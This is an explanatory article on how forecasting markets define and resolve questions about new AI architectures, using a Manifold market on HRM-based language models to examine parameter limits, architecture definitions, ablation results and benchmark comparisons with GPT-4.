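# Forecasting whether a new AI architecture reaches a capability threshold: resolution criteria and parameter counts

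## What these forecasting questions ask

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect probabilities for future events, such as the result of an election or the date of a rocket launch. Many of their questions concern artificial intelligence, and one recurring type is about whether a new kind of model will reach a certain level of ability, within a size limit, by a given date. An example is whether a language model of some new design, far smaller than GPT-4, will do as well as GPT-4 by next February. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a useful standard for comparison because its published test scores don't change. Forecasters have to guess both what laboratories will build and what anyone will be able to establish afterwards, since the company that builds the model may keep its size or design secret.

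### Prices and resolvers

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Manifold, one of the larger ones, uses play money called mana (Ṁ) and lets any user open a market. In a binary market, traders buy YES or NO shares. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, each correct share earns Ṁ1 when the question ends and each wrong share earns nothing. A trader who thinks the probability of YES is *q* and buys at a price *p* therefore expects to gain *q* − *p* per share. For example, a trader who thinks the probability is 60% and buys at 0.50 expects to gain Ṁ0.10 per share. Buying YES raises the price and buying NO lowers it until it is close to the probability traders believe, which is the argument for reading a price of 0.09 as a 9% chance.

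How much to trust the market price depends on how much mana is available to trade against. Manifold fills a trade first from limit orders, which are standing offers to buy at a stated price, and then from an automated market maker, which uses a pool of mana and a formula to price any purchase. If the pool is small, a single buyer can move the price a long way.

A question's resolution criteria are the written conditions for YES and NO, and whoever applies them is the resolver. On Manifold, the resolver is normally the user who created the question, and the site lets creators use their own judgement. Manifold's founders admitted in their launch post that this could go wrong in many ways, for instance if a creator is dishonest. Moderators can step in but rarely do. Under Manifold's guidance, they may correct blatant errors but should leave alone decisions that are defensible "even if poorly".

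Some questions end in a void resolution, which is neither YES nor NO. Manifold calls this N/A. An N/A resolution returns everyone's mana and takes back the profits of anyone who sold early. Only moderators and staff can resolve a question N/A, and Manifold tells creators not to write questions that rely on it.

On Metaculus, the other platform that matters here, users enter probabilities directly, and the site does not regard itself as a prediction market. It publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it scores each user's accuracy over time. Metaculus administrators resolve the questions. The site likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, and administrators follow them as written wherever they can. They can void a question as Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, or as Annulled if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Metaculus tells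 question writers that it rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. Determining the size of a model whose developer keeps it secret could easily take longer than that.

So a Manifold trader is partly forecasting how one person will interpret the criteria, and can ask that person in the comments. On Metaculus, staff try to interpret every question in the same way.

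### Parameters, architecture and weights

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and their number is a rough measure of the model's size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

A model's architecture specifies which operations it runs, in what order, and on what inputs. It is separate from the number of parameters and the training data, so two models with the same architecture can differ a thousandfold in size. Most large language models use the transformer, a stack of layers built around attention. Attention updates the model's representation of each token with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before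 it produces a token. Many current systems get around this limit with a chain of thought, in which they write out intermediate steps as text and then continue from them.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count its parameters. For example, anyone can download Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* and check that it has about a billion. When the weights are private, outsiders can only send the model text and get text back, so they rely on the developer to disclose the parameter count. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights private, and the usual figure for its size is an outside estimate.

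### The HRM market

A Manifold market of 2025 has all of these ingredients. Around the start of August that year a user called Jasonb opened Manifold's *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released before Feb 2026?* (2025). HRM stands for Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a design that researchers had published about a month earlier. Jasonb's description sets three conditions:

- The model must rest primarily on the HRM architecture "rather than a large transformer", though it may contain transformer-like parts such as attention.
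- It must have fewer than 100 billion parameters. For comparison Jasonb cites an estimate of 1.76 trillion for GPT-4, so the limit is about 6% of GPT-4's supposed size.
- It must beat GPT-4 on at least half of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that both models have taken. Only the exams and academic tests tabulated in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 count, together with one more test, TruthfulQA.

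The title also requires that the model be released, but Jasonb did not define "released". One trader asked what would count as a release, and what would happen if the weights stayed private and the size was only an estimate. Jasonb replied that a YES would need "solid evidence" on the size. This was the first of several clarifications about proof.

The last recorded price was 9% on 14 October 2025, with 84 traders and about Ṁ19,000 in trades. The deadline has since passed, but searches found no later copy of the page and no record of how Jasonb resolved the question. Jasonb also created a broader Manifold market, *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* by the end of 2026, which stood at 28% with 22 traders on 9 May 2026. On that date, its page still linked to the HRM question but gave no result for it.

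The 9% is an imprecise estimate. The largest holder of YES shares wrote in the comments that the position was unintended and came from a limit order left at 10%. Traders also have little incentive to correct low prices. A trader who thought the true chance was 3% could buy a NO share for 0.91 mana and expect it to be worth 0.97 on average, a gain of less than 7% on mana that might stay locked up for months. Many people who thought 9% was too high would have had better uses for their mana, so a reader can probably infer little more from the price than that traders found the event unlikely.

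### What prompted the question

Jasonb took the idea from *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* (testingthewaters, 2025), a post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. In it, testingthewaters argued that AI safety researchers had concentrated on large language models and neglected a parallel line of research into models that would learn continuously from a stream of experience, whereas today's systems train once and then stay frozen. Testingthewaters considered HRM the most promising candidate so far, and gave about a 75% chance that, before 1 February 2026, someone would release a model from this research that matched GPT-4 in language with at most a tenth as many parameters.

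The 75% forecast is far above the market's 9%, partly because the two questions are worded differently. The post would have counted a model from any branch of the research, while Jasonb's market counts only HRM. But testingthewaters thought HRM was the leading branch, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Most commenters under the post were sceptical. One gave the prediction a 10% chance, arguing that six months was too short, and added that HRM had shown nothing yet in language, mathematics or coding. Another argued that if HRM carried over easily to language, its inventors would already have applied it there. The post's author later became less confident too, partly because ARC Prize, the organisation behind one of HRM's main tests, had found that much of the result did not depend on the architecture.

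HRM also raises a worry about oversight. When a model writes out its chain of thought, a person can read it and look for signs of trouble. HRM does its intermediate work in its internal states, which leaves no text to read. IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?* describes this contrast in plain language, and *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the property that makes such models appealing also removes their most accessible audit trail. In the market's comments, Jasonb gave this as a reason to think these models are harder to interpret, and said they posted the question partly because they wanted safety researchers to start early.

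### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The design comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, most of whom work at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Their network has two modules, each made of transformer blocks, and each module keeps a state, a set of numbers that it revises over and over. The low-level module, L, is the fast one. At every step *i* it computes a new state from its own previous state, the current state of the high-level module, H, and the encoded problem *x*:

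$$z_L^i = f_L(z_L^{i-1}, z_H^{i-1}, x)$$

The H-module's state stays fixed for *T* of these steps. The H-module then updates once using the L-module's result, which gives the L-module a new context for its next *T* steps. After *N* such cycles, the network produces its answer from the H-module's final state, and a small extra output determines whether to stop or run the whole pass again. This arrangement is meant to add depth to the computation. An ordinary recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, tends to settle early into a state that further steps barely change. In HRM, each H-module update makes the L-module's state start changing again, so all *N* × *T* steps can contribute to the answer.

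Training a loop like this normally means storing every intermediate state. Wang and colleagues avoid that by assuming that the states settle to a fixed point, a state that another step would leave unchanged. They can then approximate the correction to the weights from the final states alone, so memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that trained HRMs violate this fixed-point assumption. It also found that a problem can have several fixed points, some of them wrong answers, and that HRM in effect guesses by sticking to the first one it reaches.

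The HRM results that drew attention came from a model with 27 million parameters, which Wang and colleagues trained from scratch for each kind of puzzle on about 1,000 examples. It solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and found the shortest path through 74.5% of a set of 30-by-30 mazes. The chain-of-thought models they tested solved none of either, and neither did a plain transformer of the same size trained on the same data. HRM came close to solving all the Sudokus only when they trained it on about 3.8 million puzzles, although they describe its performance in their abstract as nearly perfect. On ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from two or three examples, HRM scored 40.3% and OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

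The comparison with o3-mini-high needs some care because HRM's training data for ARC-AGI included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers that counted for the score. At test time the model solved 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and submitted its two most frequent answers. Readers on LessWrong accepted this as within the rules but were less impressed once they noticed it. One compared HRM to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which has a similar number of parameters and plays Go very well but isn't expected to write essays. That comparison seems to fit the 2025 evidence, as Wang and colleagues reported no language tests. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) reviewed this class of models in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* and called the results promising and the work still at an early stage. Jasonb's limit allowed a model about 3,700 times larger than HRM,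 but nobody had shown that the design would work at that size or on language.

### A conjunction, and two ways to fail

The market resolves YES only if, by the deadline, a developer releases a model that is primarily an HRM, has fewer than 100 billion parameters, and beats GPT-4 on half the tests they share. Because all of these conditions must be met, the probability of YES can be no higher than the probability of the least likely condition. Neither a 70-billion-parameter transformer that outscores GPT-4 nor the small HRM that solves Sudokus would meet them all.

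A question can also resolve NO because a condition can't be verified. Suppose a company offers an HRM language model with 60 billion parameters through a paid service but never publishes the parameter count. The model meets the size condition, but nobody outside the company can show that it does. The company might also keep the design secret and advertise the product only as brain-inspired, in which case outsiders can't tell whether HRM provides most of the model's capability or is a minor addition to a large transformer. Or it might report scores only on tests newer than GPT-4's, so the two models' results can't be compared. In each case, the model that YES holders bet on may exist, and they may still lose. A YES share pays only if such a model appears and the resolver accepts the evidence for it, so the share's price is an estimate of the probability that both happen.

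## Deciding whether a model counts as a new architecture

An HRM consists of transformers, but Jasonb's first condition, that a model rest on HRM "rather than a large transformer", treats the two as alternatives. Sapient's *HRM-Text-1B*, released in May 2026, a few months after the market's deadline, illustrates the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in the abstract of *HRM-Text* that the design replaces standard transformers, but they later list each of its two modules as a transformer with 16 layers.

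Both descriptions are accurate. The model runs its fast module three times and its slow module once, then repeats the sequence. Each module has 16 layers, so the eight runs produce 128 layers of computation from 32 layers of weights. Each layer contains attention and the other usual parts of a transformer, but the order of the runs and the reuse of the weights are new. An engineer could write out much the same computation as a 128-layer transformer in which many layers have identical weights. Ge and colleagues left open whether the original HRM is genuinely recurrent or works like a very deep network that runs once.

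A resolver will call HRM-Text a transformer or an HRM depending on whether they look at its parts or at how those parts are arranged. Jasonb allowed "transformer-like components", which suggests that the classification depends on the arrangement. Press descriptions don't help much. Fortune (2025) contrasted HRM with a transformer because a transformer predicts the next word from statistical patterns. That describes how developers train most transformers, and HRM-Text also writes its answers by predicting one token at a time.

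### State space layers and hybrids

Many earlier questions about new architectures concerned a different rival, Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023 to avoid a drawback of attention. Attention relates each token to every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The model also has to store data for every earlier token. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, puts this data at about 320 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model reading a million tokens.

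Mamba is a state space model. Where a transformer has an attention layer, Mamba has a layer that keeps one state of fixed size and updates it with each token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input for token $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. The layer computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ partly from the current token, so it can keep some tokens' contributions and let others fade. Researchers call this selectivity. The amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the text. But everything the model retains has to fit in the state, whereas attention can use the exact earlier tokens.

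Mamba and HRM are recurrent in different senses. Mamba carries a state from one token to the next, while HRM-Text carries its states from one pass over the text to the next and still relies on attention to move information between tokens. A rule that excludes "recurrent" models from the transformer family could therefore exclude only Mamba or both models, depending on how the resolver interprets "recurrent".

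Developers soon combined Mamba layers with attention layers. AI21 Labs' Jamba, from 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. The Jamba paper, as reposted by HackerNoon, compares three designs at 7 billion parameters, each after 50 billion tokens of training. Pure Mamba did slightly worse than pure attention, and the hybrid beat both. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, released in 2026, has 120 billion parameters. The newsletter issue *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* describes it as a hybrid of Mamba-2, transformer and mixture of experts. A mixture of experts sends each token through only some of the model's weights. If a forecasting question compares Mamba with transformers, it is unclear how to count a model like this.

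### Rules that question writers have tried

Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters ...* resolves YES if transformer-based language models make up at least 75% of the parameters in the most capable general AI system at the end of 2029. The count includes vision and planning networks and every expert in a mixture of experts, but not databases. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the market resolves NO.

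Counting parameters works for a system made of separate networks, such as a language model that controls a neural physics simulator, because one can total the weights of each. It works badly within a single network. The creator defines a language model as one whose architecture is "based primarily on transformers", so the count still depends on how one interprets that vague phrase. Parameter share also doesn't reflect what is new in HRM, because running the same weights several times adds no parameters. One trader asked the creator whether, if later methods that descend from the transformer count as transformer-based, transformers themselves would count as "ResNet-based", since they inherited their shortcut connections from that image-recognition network.

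Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has the most careful definition of a transformer in the group. (AGI is an AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.) It counts a model as a transformer if the model moves information between tokens mainly through attention. For hybrids, the creator measures this by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. This rule gives a definite answer for both Jamba and HRM-Text. Jamba is not a transformer, because attention makes up only about an eighth of those layers. HRM-Text has an unusual schedule but is still a transformer, because attention is its only way of moving information between tokens.

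Two resolvers could apply this rule to Nemotron and disagree. The creator counts linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, as attention, but counts state space layers as something else. Nemotron uses Mamba-2 state space layers, and their core computation can be rewritten as a form of linear attention.

When public information leaves the matter unclear, that creator goes by what the developer calls the model. This rule is easy to apply, and the developer's label may be the only evidence about a private model. But developers choose labels partly to sell the product, and their labels can be inconsistent. Sapient Intelligence's model card for HRM-Text describes the network as "two Transformer modules", while the paper's abstract presents it as a replacement for transformers.

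Other creators ask how much a model differs from the transformer. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* (SOTA means state of the art), a new architecture counts only if it differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from RNNs, the recurrent networks that came before them. A model that is still recognisable as a modified transformer does not count. Some models may fit neither description, and Mamba may be one of them. One trader asked whether Mamba was a transformer, and another asked the same about Monarch Mixer, a Stanford design. Jasonb's own 2026 market on frontier architecture is less strict, accepting "a significant fusion" of a transformer with other parts but not a mixture of experts.

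Some questions use a checklist to define an architecture. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027 ... use a transformer-like architecture?* requires a model to have certain parts "at its core", including multi-head self-attention, and lists permitted changes. In the comments on a similar market, Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, a trader objected to the phrase "at its core", arguing that a large system may contain several transformers alongside other pieces without any part being the core.

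The best-known question of this kind is a bet between researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, which settles on 1 January 2027. The proposition, as reproduced in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks. The suffix "-like" makes the proposition much broader but leaves its limits undefined. One trader, who had asked about mixtures of experts, complained that the bet's own page gave no details. Another reported that Rush regarded such mixtures as transformers as long as the experts are transformers. Someone also asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but the comments contain no ruling from Frankle or Rush. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) covers nearly the same event but drops "-like" from its title. The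 two questions could therefore plausibly resolve differently if the leading model is half Mamba.

The table applies these rules to HRM-Text and Jamba.

| Rule | HRM-Text | Jamba |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of parameters in transformer-based models | Transformer | Unclear, because the definition doesn't cover mixed layers |
| Attention does most of the mixing between tokens | Transformer | Not a transformer |
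| Developer's description | Both | Hybrid |
| Recognisable as a modified transformer | Probably yes | Arguable |
| "Transformer-like", as in the bet | Probably yes | No ruling |

If a very large HRM-Text beat every other language model by the end of 2026, Frankle and Rush would probably have to say that a transformer-like model had won, while someone using Jasonb's wording would say that HRM had. Forecasts on the two questions can't be compared without accounting for this difference, because a low probability that something will displace transformers is little evidence about whether a rearranged transformer will succeed.

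### What traders thought Mamba was

Manifold's *Will Mamba be the de-facto paradigm for LLMs over transformers by 2025?* required at least half of five named laboratories to use Mamba in their flagship models, but its creator didn't define "Mamba". A trader called Benthamite asked whether the term covered a model with a different state space layer in the same arrangement, or one without Mamba's special algorithm for running efficiently on graphics chips.

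Another trader, AndrewImpellitteri, suggested requiring at least three features: a state space block, a multilayer perceptron (a standard block that processes each token separately) and the hardware algorithm. The reply was that requiring the algorithm would lead to "annoying judgment calls" about whether a later algorithm was close enough to the original. The counterproposal kept both kinds of block, added selectivity, and replaced the named algorithm with a more general requirement that some key operation be designed to fit in the chip's fast memory.

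That is a better definition, because an outsider can check each item against published code. But it defines only a Mamba-like block, and doesn't specify how many of these blocks a model needs to count as a Mamba model. A trader called brunoedwards asked about a flagship model that mixes Mamba and transformer layers. In reply, brunoedwards was asked whether any major laboratory was using Mamba at all, and was referred to Benthamite's criteria. The market resolved NO, and nobody in the comments had named a flagship model that would have required a decision on whether mixed models count.

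Manifold's *Will a Mamba-based LLM of GPT 3.5 quality or greater ...*, which asked about open-source releases in 2024, came closer than Jasonb's market to needing a definition of its architecture. The two have much the same structure, with a named architecture, a reference model (here GPT-3.5) and a number of benchmarks (here at least five). The Manifold description explains what Mamba is for but not what makes a model "Mamba-based". One trader posted a model, said it was open and easily better than GPT-3.5, and asked whether it counted. By then the other conditions were apparently easy to meet, so the payout could depend on whether the model was "Mamba-based". Traders asked about hybrids again under Manifold's *Will a lab train a >=1e26 FLOP state space model before the end of 2025?*, a market about the computing power used in training.

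The HRM market could have run into the same problem. HRM-Text normalises its states differently from the 2025 design and drops the mechanism that decides when to stop, and its paper expands the initials as Hierarchical *Recurrent* Model. It still plainly descends from HRM, and most people would accept it. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a closer call because it uses one set of weights for both the fast and the slow updates. Wang and colleagues call TRM a variant of HRM, but someone holding NO shares could argue that it has a single module and so lacks the hierarchy.

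### Whether the architecture produced the gain

A model that is clearly an HRM can still score well because of something else, such as better training data. Jasonb's conditions don't address whether the architecture produced the scores. This matters to anyone who reads the market as a sign that new architectures are about to change the field, because an HRM's high score is weak evidence of that if an ordinary transformer would have done as well. Sapient's William Chen credited the architecture, telling Fortune that the first results, in June 2025, came "just with a change in the architecture".

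Three months before that article, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) had reached a different conclusion. ARC Prize ran HRM on 100 hidden puzzles from the first version of its test. HRM solved 32%, which ARC Prize found impressive for such a small model, though its developers had reported roughly 40% on public puzzles. It solved 2% on the harder second version. A team led by Konstantin Schürholt, of the AI company Ndea, then ran ablations, changing one part of the system at a time.

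In the most direct comparison, the team replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of the gap.

The outer loop, which repeats HRM's whole pass for further rounds of refinement, made much more difference. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from the extra rounds during training. A model trained with 16 rounds but given only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

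When ARC Prize dropped the 560 other puzzles and trained HRM only on the worked examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, the model's score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's performance therefore came from learning those particular puzzles. ARC Prize concluded that the architecture was not responsible for the result.

That conclusion depends on what counts as the architecture. ARC Prize uses the word for the fast and slow modules. If architecture means the arrangement of a model's computations, it includes the outer loop, and then the architecture did matter, though because of the loop rather than the brain-inspired hierarchy. ARC Prize compares the loop to the Universal Transformer, an older design that also passes its results back through the same layers.

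Ge and colleagues got a compatible result on Sudoku. They removed the slow module, doubled the fast one to eight layers, and got similar or slightly better accuracy in less than half the running time. They call this version equivalent to a plain transformer, but HRM's developers had found that a plain transformer of the same size solved none of the hardest Sudokus. The results probably differ because the version without a slow module still refines its output repeatedly, as HRM does.

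The replies from HRM's authors that ARC Prize records concern how the model identifies puzzles, not how it compares with an ordinary transformer. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives a code identifying that puzzle instead of the worked examples. It must have learned what the code stands for during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle it has never trained on. The authors told ARC Prize that changing this would require complex engineering. They also said that showing the model examples had worked well on larger datasets of this kind, but that codes worked much better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not test that claim.

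None of this carries over directly to language. ARC Prize found that the adjustable loop was important and the hierarchy was not. HRM-Text keeps the hierarchy but has no learned stopping mechanism, and it runs a fixed two cycles before it predicts a token. Its developers ran their own ablation.

### The HRM-Text ablation

Wang and colleagues changed two things besides the architecture. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict every token of a text, including the question, but they trained HRM-Text to predict only the response. They also changed the mask, which determines which tokens each token can attend to. Under the usual causal mask, each token attends only to earlier ones. Under a PrefixLM mask, the question's tokens can attend to one another in both directions, while the response stays causal. Neither change requires HRM, and Wang and colleagues tried both on a plain transformer.

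These are the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each model has about a billion parameters and was trained with about the same amount of compute.

| Training | Transformer | HRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, causal mask | 40.55 | 43.68 | 3.13 |
| Response only, causal mask | 47.72 | 50.60 | 2.88 |
| Response only, PrefixLM mask | 53.15 | 60.73 | 7.58 |

The total gain, from the top of the transformer column to the bottom of the HRM column, is 20.2 points. Wang and colleagues improve the training first, then switch to HRM. In that order, response-only training adds 7.2 points, the mask adds 5.4 and HRM adds 7.6, or 38% of the total. If the switch to HRM came first, it would add 3.1 points, or 16%. Response-only training would then add 6.9 and the mask 10.1.

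The order matters because the three gains don't simply add up. The mask adds 5.4 points to the transformer and 10.1 to HRM. The extra 4.7 points appear only when a model has both the mask and HRM's architecture, and they are credited to whichever is added last. One possible reason is that reading a question in both directions helps more when a model goes over it several times, but the ablation doesn't test this.

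The Shapley value, a common way to divide a joint gain, averages a component's contribution over the possible orders in which components could be added. The table allows three orders, since the developers report no model with the new mask and the old objective. Across these three, HRM contributes an average of 4.5 points, a little over a fifth of the total gain.

Adding HRM last doesn't always make its contribution look larger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, HRM adds 17.8 points when it comes first and 9.5 when it comes last. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it adds 16.0 points when it comes first and 2.6 when it comes last. At the stage in between, with response-only training and the causal mask, it lowers the BoolQ score by 9.3 points. Wang and colleagues describe HRM's gain as consistent across all the tests, which is true under the original training and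 the full new training, but not at this middle stage. They also give a single score for each combination and don't report how scores vary over repeated runs, so the difference between 3.13 and 2.88 on MMLU can't be distinguished from noise.

HRM's lead also depends on which transformer it is compared with. HRM does about four times as much computation per token as a single pass through its weights would need. With the same compute, the developers could instead train a transformer three times larger on the same number of tokens. The better of their two 3-billion-parameter transformers scored 56.67 on MMLU, which cuts HRM's lead to 4.1 points. For a question with a size limit, comparing models of equal size is arguably fairer, since the limit is meant to test whether an architecture gets more out of the same number of weights.

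Some of the gain may also come from repeated computation in general. On DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, the plain 1-billion-parameter transformer scored 75.30 and a transformer that simply loops through its layers scored 76.20. RINS, another design that reuses its layers, scored 79.92, and HRM scored 82.21. HRM scored highest, but RINS achieved about two-thirds of HRM's gain over the plain transformer without the two timescales.

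The paper's headline comparison is with open models that used roughly 100 to 400 times as much training compute, and it reflects all these changes at once, along with the choice of data. In the developers' tests, Llama 3.2 3B scores 58.0 on MMLU, and their plain 1-billion-parameter transformer scores 53.15 with the new training alone. A good part of the efficiency therefore does not come from HRM. The developers attribute the result to both architecture and training, and their figures support that account better than they support Chen's earlier remark.

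### A tighter wording

A question writer who wanted to ask about HRM again could replace Jasonb's first condition with something like this:

> The model counts as an HRM if, while computing each output token, it keeps at least two internal states and updates one at least twice for every update of another. Each of these two states must feed into the other's updates. The weights that perform these updates must make up more than half of the model's parameters, counting every expert but not embeddings. The layers can be of any type, and the two states may share weights. The resolver will decide from published code, weights or a technical description that covers these points, and will disregard marketing. If no such evidence is public one month after the deadline, the model does not count.

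(Embeddings are the weights that turn tokens into numbers.) Under this wording, HRM-Text counts, and so does TRM if it keeps the fast and slow schedule. Jamba doesn't, and neither does a large transformer with a small HRM attached. Ge and colleagues' version without a slow module also fails, even though it solved Sudokus just as well. Excluding it is right for a question about HRM, but a writer who cares about recurrence in general should drop the requirement for two speeds. The wording's last sentence will sometimes exclude a real HRM whose developer keeps the design secret, but without it the resolver would have to rely on the developer's advertising.

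Whether the architecture is responsible for the result is better handled in a separate question, because few developers publish the necessary comparison and requiring one would mostly add another way for the main question to resolve NO. That question could be whether the model beats a transformer with the same parameter count, training data, objective, attention mask and training compute by a stated margin on stated tests. This comparison adds the architecture last, after the other changes, so it measures how much worse the released model would be if its developers had used a transformer instead. For HRM-Text, the difference on MMLU is 7.6 points.

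## Deciding whether it matches the reference model on benchmarks

HRM-Text beats a transformer of its own size by 7.6 points on MMLU and trails GPT-4 by 25.7 points on the same exam. Jasonb's parity condition on Manifold is about GPT-4, and only the number of wins matters, however large or small the margins. The wins must make up at least half of the tests that the two models share:

$$\frac{\#\{b \in C \cap R : s_b > g_b\}}{\#(C \cap R)} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

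Here $C$ is the set of tests the candidate has taken, $R$ is the set of GPT-4 tests that count, and # means "the number of". On a test $b$, the candidate scores $s_b$ and GPT-4 scores $g_b$. The 42 tests in $R$ are the 34 exams and seven academic benchmarks in the tables of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), plus TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions.

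### HRM-Text against GPT-4

HRM-Text came out too late to decide the market, but its scores show how the rule works. Wang and colleagues reported scores on eight tests, six of which are in OpenAI's tables.

| Test | GPT-4 | HRM-Text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 86.4 | 60.7 | −25.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96.3 | 81.9 | −14.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 95.3 | 63.4 | −31.9 |
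| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 87.5 | 72.4 | −15.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | 84.5 | −7.5 |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 80.9 | 82.2 | +1.3 |

HRM-Text beats the reference model on one of six benchmarks, a ratio of 0.17. It would need to win two more, and on the closest, GSM8K, it trails by 7.5 points. The question would still have resolved NO with an earlier release.

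The single win needs checking, because DROP scores are comparable only if both teams ran the test in the same way. OpenAI gave GPT-4 three worked examples before each question and scored the answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. Wang and colleagues don't name their metric, and they may have used exact match, which gives credit only for the whole answer. HRM-Text is ahead under either metric, because the F1 score for a set of answers is never lower than the exact-match score. If 82.2 is an exact-match score, HRM-Text's lead in F1 is at least as large as the table shows.

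An outside test is more damaging. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) trained their own model on the HRM-Text design and ran the original HRM-Text for comparison. They gave the original three worked examples on DROP, as OpenAI had given GPT-4, and measured an F1 of 78.1, which is 4.1 points below the developers' figure and 2.8 below GPT-4's. They also ran HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks that HRM-Text's developers had left out. HRM-Text scored zero on it, compared with 67.0 for GPT-4. With these outside scores, HRM-Text beats GPT-4 on none of the seven benchmarks.

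It isn't clear why the DROP scores differ. According to Sapient Intelligence, HRM-Text does noticeably worse unless the user marks the prompt as text the model may read in both directions. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues ran every model except their own on software that, by their account, could not handle this correctly for Mimir, which may have lowered HRM-Text's scores. But their ARC and GSM8K scores for HRM-Text are slightly higher than the developers' own, which would be strange if its prompts had been handled incorrectly. The difference could also come from auto-guidance, which Wang and colleagues use when running the model. This method combines the model's predictions from different depths of recursion, and an outsider who runs the published weights in standard software might not use it.

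The disagreement doesn't change the resolution for HRM-Text, since matching the reference model on one benchmark in six or on none in seven means NO either way. For a model that matches on close to half the benchmarks, the resolver would have to decide whose scores to use, which Jasonb's wording does not specify.

### Who chooses the tests

The denominator in Jasonb's formula depends on which tests have been run, and usually the developer runs them. If Wang and colleagues had published only their DROP score, HRM-Text would have won one test out of one and passed. It would also have passed with DROP and any one of the other five tests. Those six selections are the only ones that give a pass, out of 63 ways to choose at least one of the six tests.

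A developer can leave out a test for ordinary reasons. According to Sapient Intelligence's model card, HRM-Text had no code in its training data and was expected to score poorly on coding, which is a good reason not to report HumanEval. But the omission affects the ratio in the same way as hiding a bad result would.

Developers of newer models may report only tests that were never run on GPT-4, in which case the formula gives zero divided by zero. A literal resolver could decide that zero wins are at least half of zero tests and resolve YES.

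Jasonb's wording doesn't require the developer to run the tests, so when the weights are public, traders can run more of them. A NO holder could start with the Advanced Placement exams for American high-school students. GPT-4 got the top grade of 5 on nine of these, so a candidate can at best tie, which doesn't count as "better". If someone ran all 42 tests, the candidate would need to win 21 of the other 33.

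A YES holder could respond by citing the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition on which GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150. The competition gives 1.5 points for each of its 25 questions left blank, so a blank answer sheet scores 37.5, which is higher than GPT-4's score. OpenAI also lists two GPT-4 scores for each exam, one with images and one without. On the AMC 12 these are 60 and 48, and Jasonb's criteria don't specify which one counts.

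### A fixed list or an average

The simplest solution is to choose the benchmarks in advance, for example OpenAI's seven academic benchmarks, and require the model to win on at least four. A question writer could instead compare the two models' average scores on those seven tests, which would account for the size of each win or loss. The table applies both rules to the scores that Schneider-Kamp and colleagues measured. Its last column shows how many losing tests would have to go unreported for the model to pass under Jasonb's original rule.

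| Model | Parameters | Wins out of seven | Average | Losses to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not published | – | 86.5 | – |
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 0 | 62.1 | Can't pass |
| Mimir v1.5 | 1.8 billion | 2 | 82.5 | 3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 billion | 2 | 78.2 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 3 | 86.1 | 1 |

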